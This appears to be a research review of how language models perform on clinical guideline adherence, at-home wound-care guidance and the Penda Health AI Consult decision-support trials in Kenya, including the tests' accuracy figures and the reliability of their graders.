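Lingshu-32B was the best of the ten models at identifying the current step from the video, but it was right only 39.4% of the time. Models often made the state-tracking error of taking a repeated step, such as a second round of stapling, as a sign that the phase was over. As in the simulated consultations, models performed much worse when they had to establish the facts themselves. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may interpret the videos better.

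### Supplying the guideline text

The list of steps in each phase was only about 400 tokens long, but it raised Lingshu-32B's score by 20 points. Many developers use a larger version of the same safeguard, in which a system finds the relevant guideline and gives it to the model. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The study, which Google published in November 2026, uses *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians with a long article on each condition.

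Gemini 3 Flash extracted diagnoses, tests, complications and branching treatment plans from 354 articles in the US edition, and wrote patient scenarios from them. The main test has 3,200 scenarios, divided equally among diagnosis, investigations, treatment and complications. Each model wrote a free-text plan, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded it on a four-point scale:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Adherent | Matches the recommendation or is an appropriate alternative |
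| Minor deviation | Suboptimal but safe, such as leaving out routine monitoring |
| Moderate deviation | A clinically significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm |
| Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign |

Bergamaschi and colleagues ran seven Gemini models five times on each scenario. The next table shows the share of plans that followed the guidelines for the weakest and strongest models.

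| What the model had besides the scenario | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Web search results | 71.9% | 83.4% |
| Full articles that the model chose by title | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Excerpts that the model chose | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The right article in full | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The right excerpt | 86.1% | 96.2% |

Giving Gemini 3.8 Flash the right article removed 55% of its deviations from the guidelines, and giving it the right excerpt removed 77%. The weaker model also improved, but even with the right article it did worse than the stronger model without any added text. Web search helped little, perhaps because the models already knew most of the US recommendations.

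Bergamaschi and colleagues also had each model draft four plans and merge them, a method loosely similar to the voting that solved the Towers of Hanoi. This raised adherence by 2.2 points on average and by only one point for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the deviations had been random, comparing four drafts should have removed many more of them. Most deviations probably recur from draft to draft, in which case new information would help more than another attempt.

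Excerpts worked better than full articles because an article covers many kinds of patient, and the model sometimes made the wrong-branch error described earlier, following guidance meant for a different kind. In one scenario, a patient had back pain and weakness in the foot, for which the guideline recommends an immediate MRI scan. With the excerpt, Gemini 3.8 Flash usually ordered the scan. With the full article, it usually delayed or declined it, applying a rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. Misapplied criteria of this kind occurred in 2.0% of plans with the full article and 0.8% with the excerpt, according to a breakdown that Gemini 3.8 Flash made and no clinician checked.

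An excerpt can also leave out something the patient needs. A scenario about Crohn's disease with an infected tract near the anus came from the article's section on investigations. Given that section, the model ordered every required test but no antibiotics, which the article recommends only in its treatment section. Another common fault, with either kind of text, was making the right action conditional, for example "if symptoms persist", when the guideline called for it at once.

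Major deviations occurred in fewer than 1% of plans for every model and every kind of support. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rate fell from 0.49% with no support to 0.18% with the right excerpt. Even the lower rate could harm many people if a health system used the model for every consultation.

### The wrong article and the wrong edition

A system has to find a guideline before it can use it. When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five titles from the list of 354, it included the right article for 97.3% of treatment scenarios but only 56.1% of diagnosis scenarios. The condition is usually known in a treatment scenario, so the title is easy to pick. For diagnosis, the model would first have to infer the right disease from symptoms that may fit dozens.

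Selecting more articles makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also adds irrelevant text. Adherence was 87.0% with one article and barely improved beyond three. With up to nine allowed, selection precision fell to 19%, so most of the text the model had to read was about other conditions.

The system may also find an outdated guideline. Until 2025, US guidance for mildly raised blood pressure recommended drugs for patients whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 10%. New guidance introduced a different risk calculator and lowered the threshold to 7.5%. In one scenario, a 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4% would have received only lifestyle advice under the old guidance but should now receive a drug as well.

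Bergamaschi and colleagues built 630 scenarios around changes in clinical recommendations. Unaided, the seven models followed the current recommendation 70.9% of the time on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and giving the models the updated article raised it by 15.0. When given the outdated article, every model did much worse than it had unaided.

Guidelines that differ between countries caused the same problem. US guidance recommends a statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whereas UK guidance offers one routinely only when the ten-year cardiovascular risk is at least 10%. A 46-year-old woman with diabetes and a risk of 4.5% should therefore start a statin in Chicago but not in London. In 731 pairs of scenarios built on such differences, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions than on the international ones when they had no article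 to consult. Giving them the matching international article raised their scores on the international versions by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, while giving them an article for the wrong region lowered their scores sharply.

Some plans for British patients mentioned the NHS and told the patient to call 999, yet applied American thresholds. A hurried reader could easily assume from the British terms that the plan follows British guidance. This is a latent failure, because nothing in the plan stops the clinician from carrying it out.

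Models tend to follow whatever guideline they receive, so supplying one helps if it is the right one and does harm if it is not. An ordinary program can prevent some of this harm by checking a guideline's date and region before the model sees it, if someone keeps the library up to date. The program cannot choose the right guideline for a patient whose disease has not been identified.

### Recognising a recommendation and applying it

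A model that has learned a recommendation may still fail to use it. Tan, Dai and colleagues tried to measure this gap in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. Their test, CPGBench (March 2026), contains 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it.

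Each conversation serves two tasks. In the detection task, the tested model reads the whole conversation and must identify the recommendation in it. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the tested model writes the next reply. A model judge then decides whether the reply is consistent with the recommendation. The eight tested models came out between April 2024 and August 2025.

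| Model | Recommendation detected | Recommendation applied | Guideline's title given correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 63.2% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 50.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 41.8% | 7.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.4% | 21.8% | 5.3% |

GPT-5 and Llama3-8B detected recommendations equally often, but GPT-5 applied them almost three times as often. All eight models detected recommendations more often, but applied them less often, when a mistake or delay could cause death or severe harm within days. GPT-5 detected 86.9% of these 6,632 recommendations and applied 61.3%.

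Tan and colleagues interpret the gap as the difference between knowing guidelines and being able to apply them, but the gap probably overstates that difference. In the detection task, the recommendation is already in the conversation, so a model can find it without having known it before. In the adherence task, a model that sensibly asks another question before giving advice may get no credit. On the other hand, the judge could be lenient. When a guideline recommended tebentafusp, a drug for a cancer of the eye, the judge accepted a GPT-4o reply that mentioned only newer treatments such as immunotherapy.

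Still, GPT-5 and Llama3-8B did the same tasks, so these problems can't explain such a large difference between them. Clinicians also need to know where a recommendation comes from to check it, and even GPT-5 gave the right title less than a third of the time. A system that supplies the guideline can show the source itself.

Telling a model to reason step by step may not be enough to make it apply a rule it has learned. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia tested this on a protocol for sudden hearing loss caused by damage to the inner ear or its nerve. The instruction raised adherence from 1.6% to 58.9% for a contrasting condition, but lowered it from 54.5% to 25.1% for the sudden hearing loss itself. They then added a verification module, a program that checks the reasoning as the model writes and corrects any passage that breaks a rule. Adherence rose to 83.5% for the sudden hearing loss and 77.9%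 for the contrasting condition. But the test covers a single protocol with cases generated from templates, and experts would have to write new rules for every other protocol.

### Why the scores cannot be compared

The best results in these tests range from 45% to 96%, but they measure different things.

| Test | Text supplied | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP, facts given | Full guideline | The correct final decision | 75.8% (Qwen3-235B) |
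| MEGA-CDP, model asks | Full guideline | The correct final decision | 45.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| *BMJ Best Practice* | None | An adherent or acceptable plan | 83.1% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| *BMJ Best Practice* | Right excerpt | An adherent or acceptable plan | 96.2% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CPGBench | None | One recommendation applied in the next reply | 63.2% (GPT-5) |

The use of newer models explains only some of the spread in scores. With the full guideline, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the correct decision in 65.1% of MEGA-CDP cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, scored 77.5% on the BMJ scenarios with the full article. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at following guidelines, so the BMJ test is probably easier or its grading more generous. The grader accepts appropriate alternatives, and if a plan refers the patient to the right specialist, it doesn't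 penalise the plan for omitting steps the specialist would take.

None of these three tests uses real patients. Cases written from a guideline have known answers, and researchers can produce thousands of them, including rare combinations that few hospitals see. But the model that wrote MEGA-CDP's stories was instructed to include only the facts in the pathway. Real records have irrelevant findings, missing results and contradictions, so accuracy on them would probably be lower. Flaws in the cases can also lower the tested model's score. Clinicians who reviewed CPGBench's conversations judged nearly all of them suitable for the test, but found a clinical shortcoming in about 55%, such as too little information about a treatment's risks.

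Model graders add their own errors. Bergamaschi and colleagues report that their grader agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of 200 plans, but they had tuned the grader on the same plans, and the physicians had seen an earlier version's grade before giving their own. The physicians found fault with 42 plans, and the grader passed 13 of these as adherent, a recall of 69%. It also marked down 8 of the 158 plans (5%) that the physicians accepted. That error rate is higher than the 3.8% of plans that fell short with the right excerpt, so that 3.8% may reflect the grader's errors as much as the model's. The physicians found a major deviation in only one plan. The grader caught it, but one example is too few to show that it would catch others, and the low rates of major deviation are reliable only if it does.

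CPGBench's judge had a similar problem with borderline answers. It agreed closely with human annotators on detection, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but this excludes the 41% of answers that the annotators rated as partial matches. The judge had to mark each of those right or wrong, and it marked about four-fifths of them right.

A grader that works from a detailed list of recommendations may also favour long plans. A model can easily list every test and referral, whereas a physician in a short appointment writes down what matters most. This may partly explain why primary care physicians without AI help wrote adherent plans for only 50.5% of 200 BMJ scenarios. Extra tests and referrals cost money and can lead to further procedures that the patient doesn't need.

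Finally, departing from a guideline can be the right decision. Most guidelines deal with one disease, but an elderly patient may have five, with treatments that interfere with each other. Patients may also refuse a treatment, and a clinic may not have the recommended test. Perfect adherence would therefore be the wrong target for a model on a hospital ward. It is more reasonable in these tests, because each case came from a guideline that was meant to fit it, and most of the recorded deviations are probably real mistakes. In ordinary care, more of the departures would be justified, and someone would have to look at the reasons for them, not just the adherence score, to distinguish them from mistakes.

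## Guiding patients through wound care

The guideline tests supplied the facts of each case, either in the text or through a simulated patient. An assistant helping someone change a dressing at home has much less information. Even complete written instructions don't show what the patient is holding or whether the last step went well. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, collected questions from patients during such a procedure and put them to language models.

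### What the patients asked

The 73 patients, aged 72.5 on average, were having Mohs surgery, in which the surgeon removes a skin cancer in thin layers and examines each one before deciding whether to cut further. While they waited for the surgeon to close the wound, they practised dressing a mock wound with the supplies they would later use at home. A recorded voice led them through 14 steps, including cleaning the counter, washing their hands and the wound, covering the wound with Vaseline and a non-stick dressing, and taping the dressing down. A medically trained researcher chose the recordings and answered questions. The patients wore a smartwatch, and nobody told them what the assistant could perceive.

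Fifty-seven of the patients asked 171 questions. They resolved 11 of these themselves, and the other 160 needed a reply.

| What the patient wanted | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To know how to do a step, or what to do | 85 | "Does it make any difference what side?" |
| To identify or find an object | 36 | "Is this the tape?" |
| To hear the instruction again or more clearly | 24 | "I did not understand that." |
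| To know whether a step was done well enough | 9 | Is this dressing the right size? |
| Help with a physical difficulty | 6 | The backing won't come off the tape |

Answering 67 of the 160 questions (41.9%) required information beyond the procedure itself. Forty-five depended on the visible result of an action, such as whether the dressing covered the wound. Twenty-one depended on the surroundings, such as which object was the tape, and five on what the patient had already done. A few depended on more than one of these.

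Patients also differed in how they used the assistant. After a patient asked about something visible, their next question was also about something visible 60% of the time, compared with 39.6% expected from the steps alone. Some patients used the assistant to get instructions and others to check what they saw, so its error rate would vary from patient to patient.

### The same questions, put to seven models

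Bali and colleagues replayed all 171 questions to seven models from 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model read a transcript, without pictures, that began with the instruction for the current step and ended with the question.

| Text the model had | Replies with at least one error (mean of seven models) |
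|---|---|
| The conversation | 68% |
| The conversation and the full procedure | 63% |
| The conversation, the procedure and a four-page aftercare handout | 55% |

Giving the models relevant text helped, as it did with clinical guidelines, but even the best model made an error in 39% of its replies when it had all the available information.

Models do much better on questions that patients ask outside the task. In *The Utility of Artificial Intelligence Platforms for Post‐Operative Mohs Micrographic Surgery Questions*, Shelton, Patel and colleagues (2026) had eight surgeons rate answers to 12 common questions about recovery from the same operation, such as when the patient can shower. GPT-4o averaged 4.11 out of 5 for accuracy. *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) reports that an assistant that drew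 on vetted text reached 98.4% accuracy on simulated postoperative questions. The scales are not equivalent, since a surgeon can rate an incomplete answer highly. Still, all 12 of Shelton's questions could be answered without information about what the patient was holding.

Two researchers, one of them a medical professional, wrote a reference reply to each wound-care question using only the text. They also sorted the models' errors into five types.

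| Error | Situation | Model's reply | Reference reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance | The patient can't tell which side of the dressing is which | The shiny side goes on the wound | Either side is fine |
| Unseen state treated as known | The patient asks whether a packet is the Vaseline | Yes, it appears to be | The Vaseline is in a labelled packet |
| Too early | The patient asks whether to throw away the old gauze | Yes, and now wash the wound | Yes |
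| Question unanswered | The patient seems to confuse the gauze with the non-stick dressing | Pat the wound dry with the gauze | How to tell the two apart |
| Known facts ignored | The patient has just cleaned the counter and asks how the assistant knows it is clean | It doesn't know, so wipe the counter down | It should be clean, because the patient has cleaned it |

When the models had all the text, wrong guidance made up 41% to 59% of each model's errors. Treating an unseen state as known made up 14% to 37%, and moving on too early made up 7% to 26%. So many of the errors would probably have remained even if the models could have seen the patient.

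GPT-4o graded all the replies, including its own. It agreed with human reviewers about 84% of the time on whether a reply contained an error, and it did not grade its own replies more leniently than those of other models. Nobody checked how well it distinguished the five types. The distinctions can be fine, as in the last row of the table, where the model's reply that it can't see the counter is honest but still fails because it overlooks what the patient did.

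### Moving on before the patient is ready

Giving models the full procedure reduced errors overall but made them more likely to announce the next step too early. Bali and colleagues compared each model's replies to the same question with and without the procedure, and reviewed by hand the pairs in which the grader had flagged a change. The reply jumped ahead only with the procedure in 35 pairs, and only without it in seven.

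The increase occurred in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding the handout did not have this effect, which suggests that the list of steps caused the increase, not the amount of text.

One patient, whose current step was washing their hands, asked "Do I do it?" When GPT-4o was given only the conversation, it told the patient to wash their hands thoroughly. When it was also given the procedure, it added that the patient could put the bag of supplies on the counter once their hands were clean. Another patient asked whether the dressing was called "Tefla" or "Telfa". GPT-4.1 gave the correct name with or without the procedure, but when it had the procedure, it also told the patient to remove the gauze from the wound.

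The procedure lists the order of the steps but doesn't record which ones the patient has finished. A model given the procedure will often announce the next step unless something in the conversation stops it, while a model without the procedure usually has no next step to announce. In the arithmetic test, a model could keep a correct record of its progress by reading its own working, but a wound care patient carries out the steps at the sink, and they appear in the transcript only when the patient mentions them.

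The effect is small. The 35 new errors affected about 3% of the 1,197 pairs of replies (171 questions for each of seven models), while the procedure reduced the overall error rate by five percentage points. Many of the early replies may also have been mild. Bali and colleagues print one example for each of the six affected models, and four of these told the patient to finish the current step first. A patient can follow that advice safely, but has to remember two instructions at once. The other two only told the patient to go on, which could lead someone to tape down a dressing that is too small, a latent failure.

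An ordinary program could withhold each step from the model until the patient reports finishing the previous one. Bali and colleagues did not test this. It would prevent the model from using later steps in its other answers, and patients can be mistaken about having finished a step.

### Explicit instructions and newer models

To see whether clearer instructions would be enough, Bali and colleagues repeated the test with added instructions. They told each model not to assume anything about the patient that it could not observe, and to offer a description, a criterion or a clarifying question instead. They also told it not to move on until the conversation showed that the current step was complete. They used the three original models that were still available (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1) and three newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash).

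The mean error rate over all models and levels of context was 47.5%, compared with 62% in the first test. Half of the models had changed, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of the instructions alone. Individual models averaged between 36.3% and 59.1%, and the lowest rate for any combination of model and context was 28.1%.

All five types of error persisted. Claude Haiku 4.5 still confirmed a packet of Vaseline that it could not see, and GPT-4.1 told a patient to take off a bandage that was the mock wound. Other cases are less clear. In one, a patient said something close to "hands washed, done, dry", and GPT-4o-mini went on to the next step. The reference reply told the patient to dry their hands, but a person given only those words might have made the same mistake.

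The low error rates are probably too high because of mistakes in the grading. Suppose that the grader is wrong about 16% of replies, whether or not they contain an error. A true error rate *t* would then produce a measured rate of

measured rate = 0.84*t* + 0.16(1 − *t*)

If the grader's mistakes were evenly spread, a measured 28.1% would correspond to a true rate of about 18%, and a measured 55% to about 57%. The real mistakes may be less even, but the best result was probably better than measured. The rerun included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so their performance is unknown.

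### Answer, describe, ask or admit ignorance

A system that refused to answer whenever it lacked a fact would be safe but of little help to a patient partway through treating a wound. The reference replies included more helpful alternatives to refusing. Of the 171 replies, 36 described the object in question, five gave a criterion the patient could check, such as whether the dressing covered the whole wound, and four asked what the patient meant. Bali and colleagues used these replies to develop a scheme for choosing a reply based on what the assistant knows and what the patient can find out.

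| Reply | When it fits | Response to "Is this the tape?" | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The assistant knows that this is the tape | Yes | The patient learns nothing about the assistant's limits |
| Describe | The assistant knows what the tape looks like, and the patient can look | It is white, cloth-like and about an inch wide | The patient has to judge |
| Ask | The assistant doesn't know which object the patient means, and the patient can read the label | What does the label say? | It takes an extra exchange in the middle of the task |
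| Admit ignorance | Neither of them can tell | The assistant can't confirm it, so bring it to the next visit | The patient has to decide alone for now |

The right kind of reply depends on the patient as well as the question. A description of the tape doesn't help someone who can't see it well, and a person dressing a wound on their own face may need a mirror to check the result. Bali and colleagues suggest that an assistant could learn from each exchange which kinds of reply a patient can use.

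Nobody has tested the scheme with patients. *ProcAgent* (2026) describes a system that makes part of the choice, deciding for each question whether it can reply from the text or needs to look at the scene. It can also help for the model to ask questions. *AQuA* (2026) trained two small models to ask for clarification when a question about a picture was highly ambiguous. After a single hint, they answered 80% and 73% of 100 such questions correctly, but GPT-5 wrote the hints, and a patient's answers would be less clear.

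Getting models to ask for help is harder. In *CLEAR* (2026), a test with medical questions, models could choose between one wrong answer and a request for help. On average they asked for help only 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random choice. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that an explicit option to abstain made models decline more safely, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. A list of four permitted replies might therefore work better than a general warning. But the instructions in the wound-care rerun already named describing and asking as alternatives, and the models often didn't use them.

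### Assistants that can see the task

Many of the 67 questions that could not be answered from the procedure could be answered with a camera. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest everyday test. For two weeks, 20 blind and low-vision people photographed things around them and asked an app that ran GPT-4o about them. It answered 22.2% of their requests incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. Some errors were hard to notice, such as giving a medicine dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. The participants still rated the app as fairly trustworthy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably read a label better.

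Judging whether someone has done a step properly is harder than naming an object. *SiMing-Bench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 200 videos of medical students performing resuscitation and the examiners' scoring sheet. Two physicians who scored the steps separately agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.73). The best model, GPT-5.2, reached 0.05 against the physicians' scores, barely above chance. Cutting the videos into one clip per step raised the best result only to 0.075, so finding the right moment in the video was not the main difficulty.

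An assistant that watches also has to decide when to speak. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, studied recordings in which a human instructor guided someone through a task while watching through that person's head-mounted camera. For each piece of necessary help that the instructor gave unprompted, they marked when the first signs of need appeared, when the need became clear, and when help stopped being useful. A model's comment scores 0 if its content is wrong or it falls outside this period. Otherwise its score depends on its timing:

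- before the need is clear: 1 − 0.7*a*², where *a* is the share of the time between the first signs and clear need that still remains
- after the need is clear: √cos(90° × *b*), where *b* is the share of the remaining useful time that has passed

Suppose the first signs of a mistake appear at 0 seconds, the mistake is clear at 4 seconds, and a warning is useless from 14 seconds onward. A correct warning scores 0.83 at 2 seconds, 1 at 4 seconds and 0.84 at 9 seconds.

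No system averaged as much as 0.07 for unprompted help, and Gemini 3.8 Live, released in September 2026, scored 0.063 on one set of recordings and 0.020 on the other. The human instructors scored 0.92 and 0.88, but those figures are inflated because the scoring is based on the help they actually gave, so a model that offered different but equally useful advice would get no credit. Even under this scoring, when Zhao and colleagues told Gemini when to speak, its score on the first set rose to 0.259, and a description of what had just happened raised it to 0.354. Timing was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

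A fixed rule for when an assistant should speak would not work well for everyone. In one set of recordings, only 12.9% of completed steps required the instructor's help, compared with 65.9% in the other, where people relied more on being told what to do. An assistant that announced the next step after each one was completed would suit the second group much better than the first.

Models that watch a task can also jump ahead, as the text-only models did in wound care. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models on recorded tasks. In one, a cook about to measure salt needed a reminder to use a clean, dry spoon. GPT-5.2 stayed silent, and most of the models that did respond went on to later steps. Across the whole test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 33.0 out of 100 for routine instructions but 20.2 for pointing out errors.

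A model sometimes detects an event but fails to report it. *LiveCue* (2026) examined 55 events that Qwen3.8-27B should have reported while processing a video but did not. When asked directly whether each event had happened, the model answered yes for 54. If this holds for wound care, a patient may find out more reliably whether a dressing is in place by asking the model than by waiting for a warning.

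Training can improve the timing, although some published scores measure it poorly. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) examined two cooking tests in which a model must decide every five seconds whether a step is complete and whether something has gone wrong. On one test, a timer that raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step, without using the video, beat every published score for detecting mistakes. Ordinary training on the other test's recordings taught a small model to confirm 34.5% of the correctly performed steps before they ended.

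To keep the model from relying on elapsed time to judge whether a step was finished, Chen trained it on pairs of moments from the same recording. Each pair showed two steps the same length of time after they began, one finished and the other still under way, so the model had to use the picture to tell them apart. On a test it had not trained on, it confirmed 59% of correctly performed steps on time, compared with 30% for an earlier model built on the same base.

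These video tests of timing all used recordings, so nobody could reply to the assistant. A real patient can say "I'm not finished yet", in which case a premature instruction does no harm. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends that studies report whether the wearer can recognise, reject or correct a wrong prompt. This would be especially useful for wound care, where the person best placed to catch the assistant's mistake is often doing the procedure for the first time.

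## A model that checks clinicians' work in Kenya

AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health in Kenya, uses a language model to check clinicians' work, whereas in the wound-care tests a model guided a person and nobody checked the model. AI Consult reads the clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes, but the clinician still makes every decision.

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after about three years of medical training. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one officer says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

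### From advice on request to automatic alerts

In 2019 and 2020, Penda built its first checker, a set of decision trees in its records system to remind officers of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that guideline adherence rose from the national level of 40% to over 90% within a year, with help from other quality programmes. But the trees did little for the many conditions they didn't cover.

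The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, could comment on any case, but only if the officer pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Officers often skipped it when a case looked familiar, so it could not catch mistakes in cases they wrongly thought were simple.

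In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 uses of this version. In 62% of them, the officer changed nothing in the notes. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and officers adopted at least part of it in 67 of those. Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice, although a rate of 7.8% would produce about eight cases. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

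The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Each time an officer finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the system sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The prompt also contains a summary of the relevant guidelines, information about what Penda's clinics can do, and examples of each level of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

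| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis, but the patient's blood test also showed a low haemoglobin level and unusually small red cells. The model flagged that the diagnosis did not explain the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency to the record.

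Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

Penda set the threshold for each colour mainly by changing the prompt. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because an officer needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's history triggered so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the rule. Testing also exposed a fault in which acknowledging one alert started a check of half-written notes and so produced another.

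### Getting officers to act on the alerts

To find out whether officers were responding, Penda measured how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red. It also ran the model silently for officers without the tool to calculate the same figure for them.

In the first month, officers in both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the alerts were making little difference. This was partly because the system was slow and officers did not always see the alerts in time. Penda fixed the software and began a campaign in March 2025. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, managers coached officers individually, and each officer learned how their share of visits left in red compared with everyone else's. That share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

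The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that officers learned to avoid mistakes before any warning. The officers may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Because the left-in-red rate measures agreement with the model, rewarding a low rate also puts some pressure on officers to follow wrong advice.

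### Fewer errors in the notes

The first study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned 57 officers to use the tool and 49 to work without it. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on a five-point scale, without knowing which officers had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

The table shows the results from March onward, after the campaign began. The error rates are approximate and are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

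| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on treatment errors was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22). This disagreement makes the error rates uncertain, but it can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because the physicians didn't know which group a visit belonged to.

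A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. If an officer asked the right question but didn't record the answer, the rater would see an error, so more complete notes could be mistaken for better care. The physicians' ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of records showed a 22% reduction. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that having a language model check their notes may lead officers to write in ways that language models rate highly. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

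The ratings also show that an alert's colour was a better guide to errors in treatment than to errors in tests. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits whose last treatment check was red, 54% of those with yellow and 34% of those with green, so errors were still common when the check was green. For tests, the colour made almost no difference, with errors in 29% of red cases and 31% of green ones.

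Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 38% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant.

### A trial that followed the patients

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), made patients' health its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. This cluster-randomised trial assigned the 103 officers by chance to work with or without AI Consult, and each patient belonged to their officer's group. If patients had been randomised instead, officers would have used the tool with some patients and carried over what they learned to the others.

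Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failure meant a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. Kenyan family physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which reported events counted as treatment failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with the tool having no effect.

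The raw percentages slightly favour the group without the tool, but the adjusted figure favours the group with it. One likely reason is that the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where more officers had the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is better but too uncertain to show a benefit.

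The trial found clearer improvements in the records. The panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The odds ratio for treatment plans was 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34). Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the model may have written some of the text that the panel rated.

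Counts of particular decisions changed much less. Among patients with a fever, 42% received proper antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, where giving no antibiotics counted as proper if none were needed. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was significant, and the fever group had only 315 patients. In an unplanned analysis, spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

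### Why better notes did not mean healthier patients

Diagnoses, prescriptions and notes are process measures (what the clinician did), while treatment failure is an outcome (what happened to the patient). A process can improve without a visible change in outcomes for several reasons, and the Kenyan data support some of these reasons better than others.

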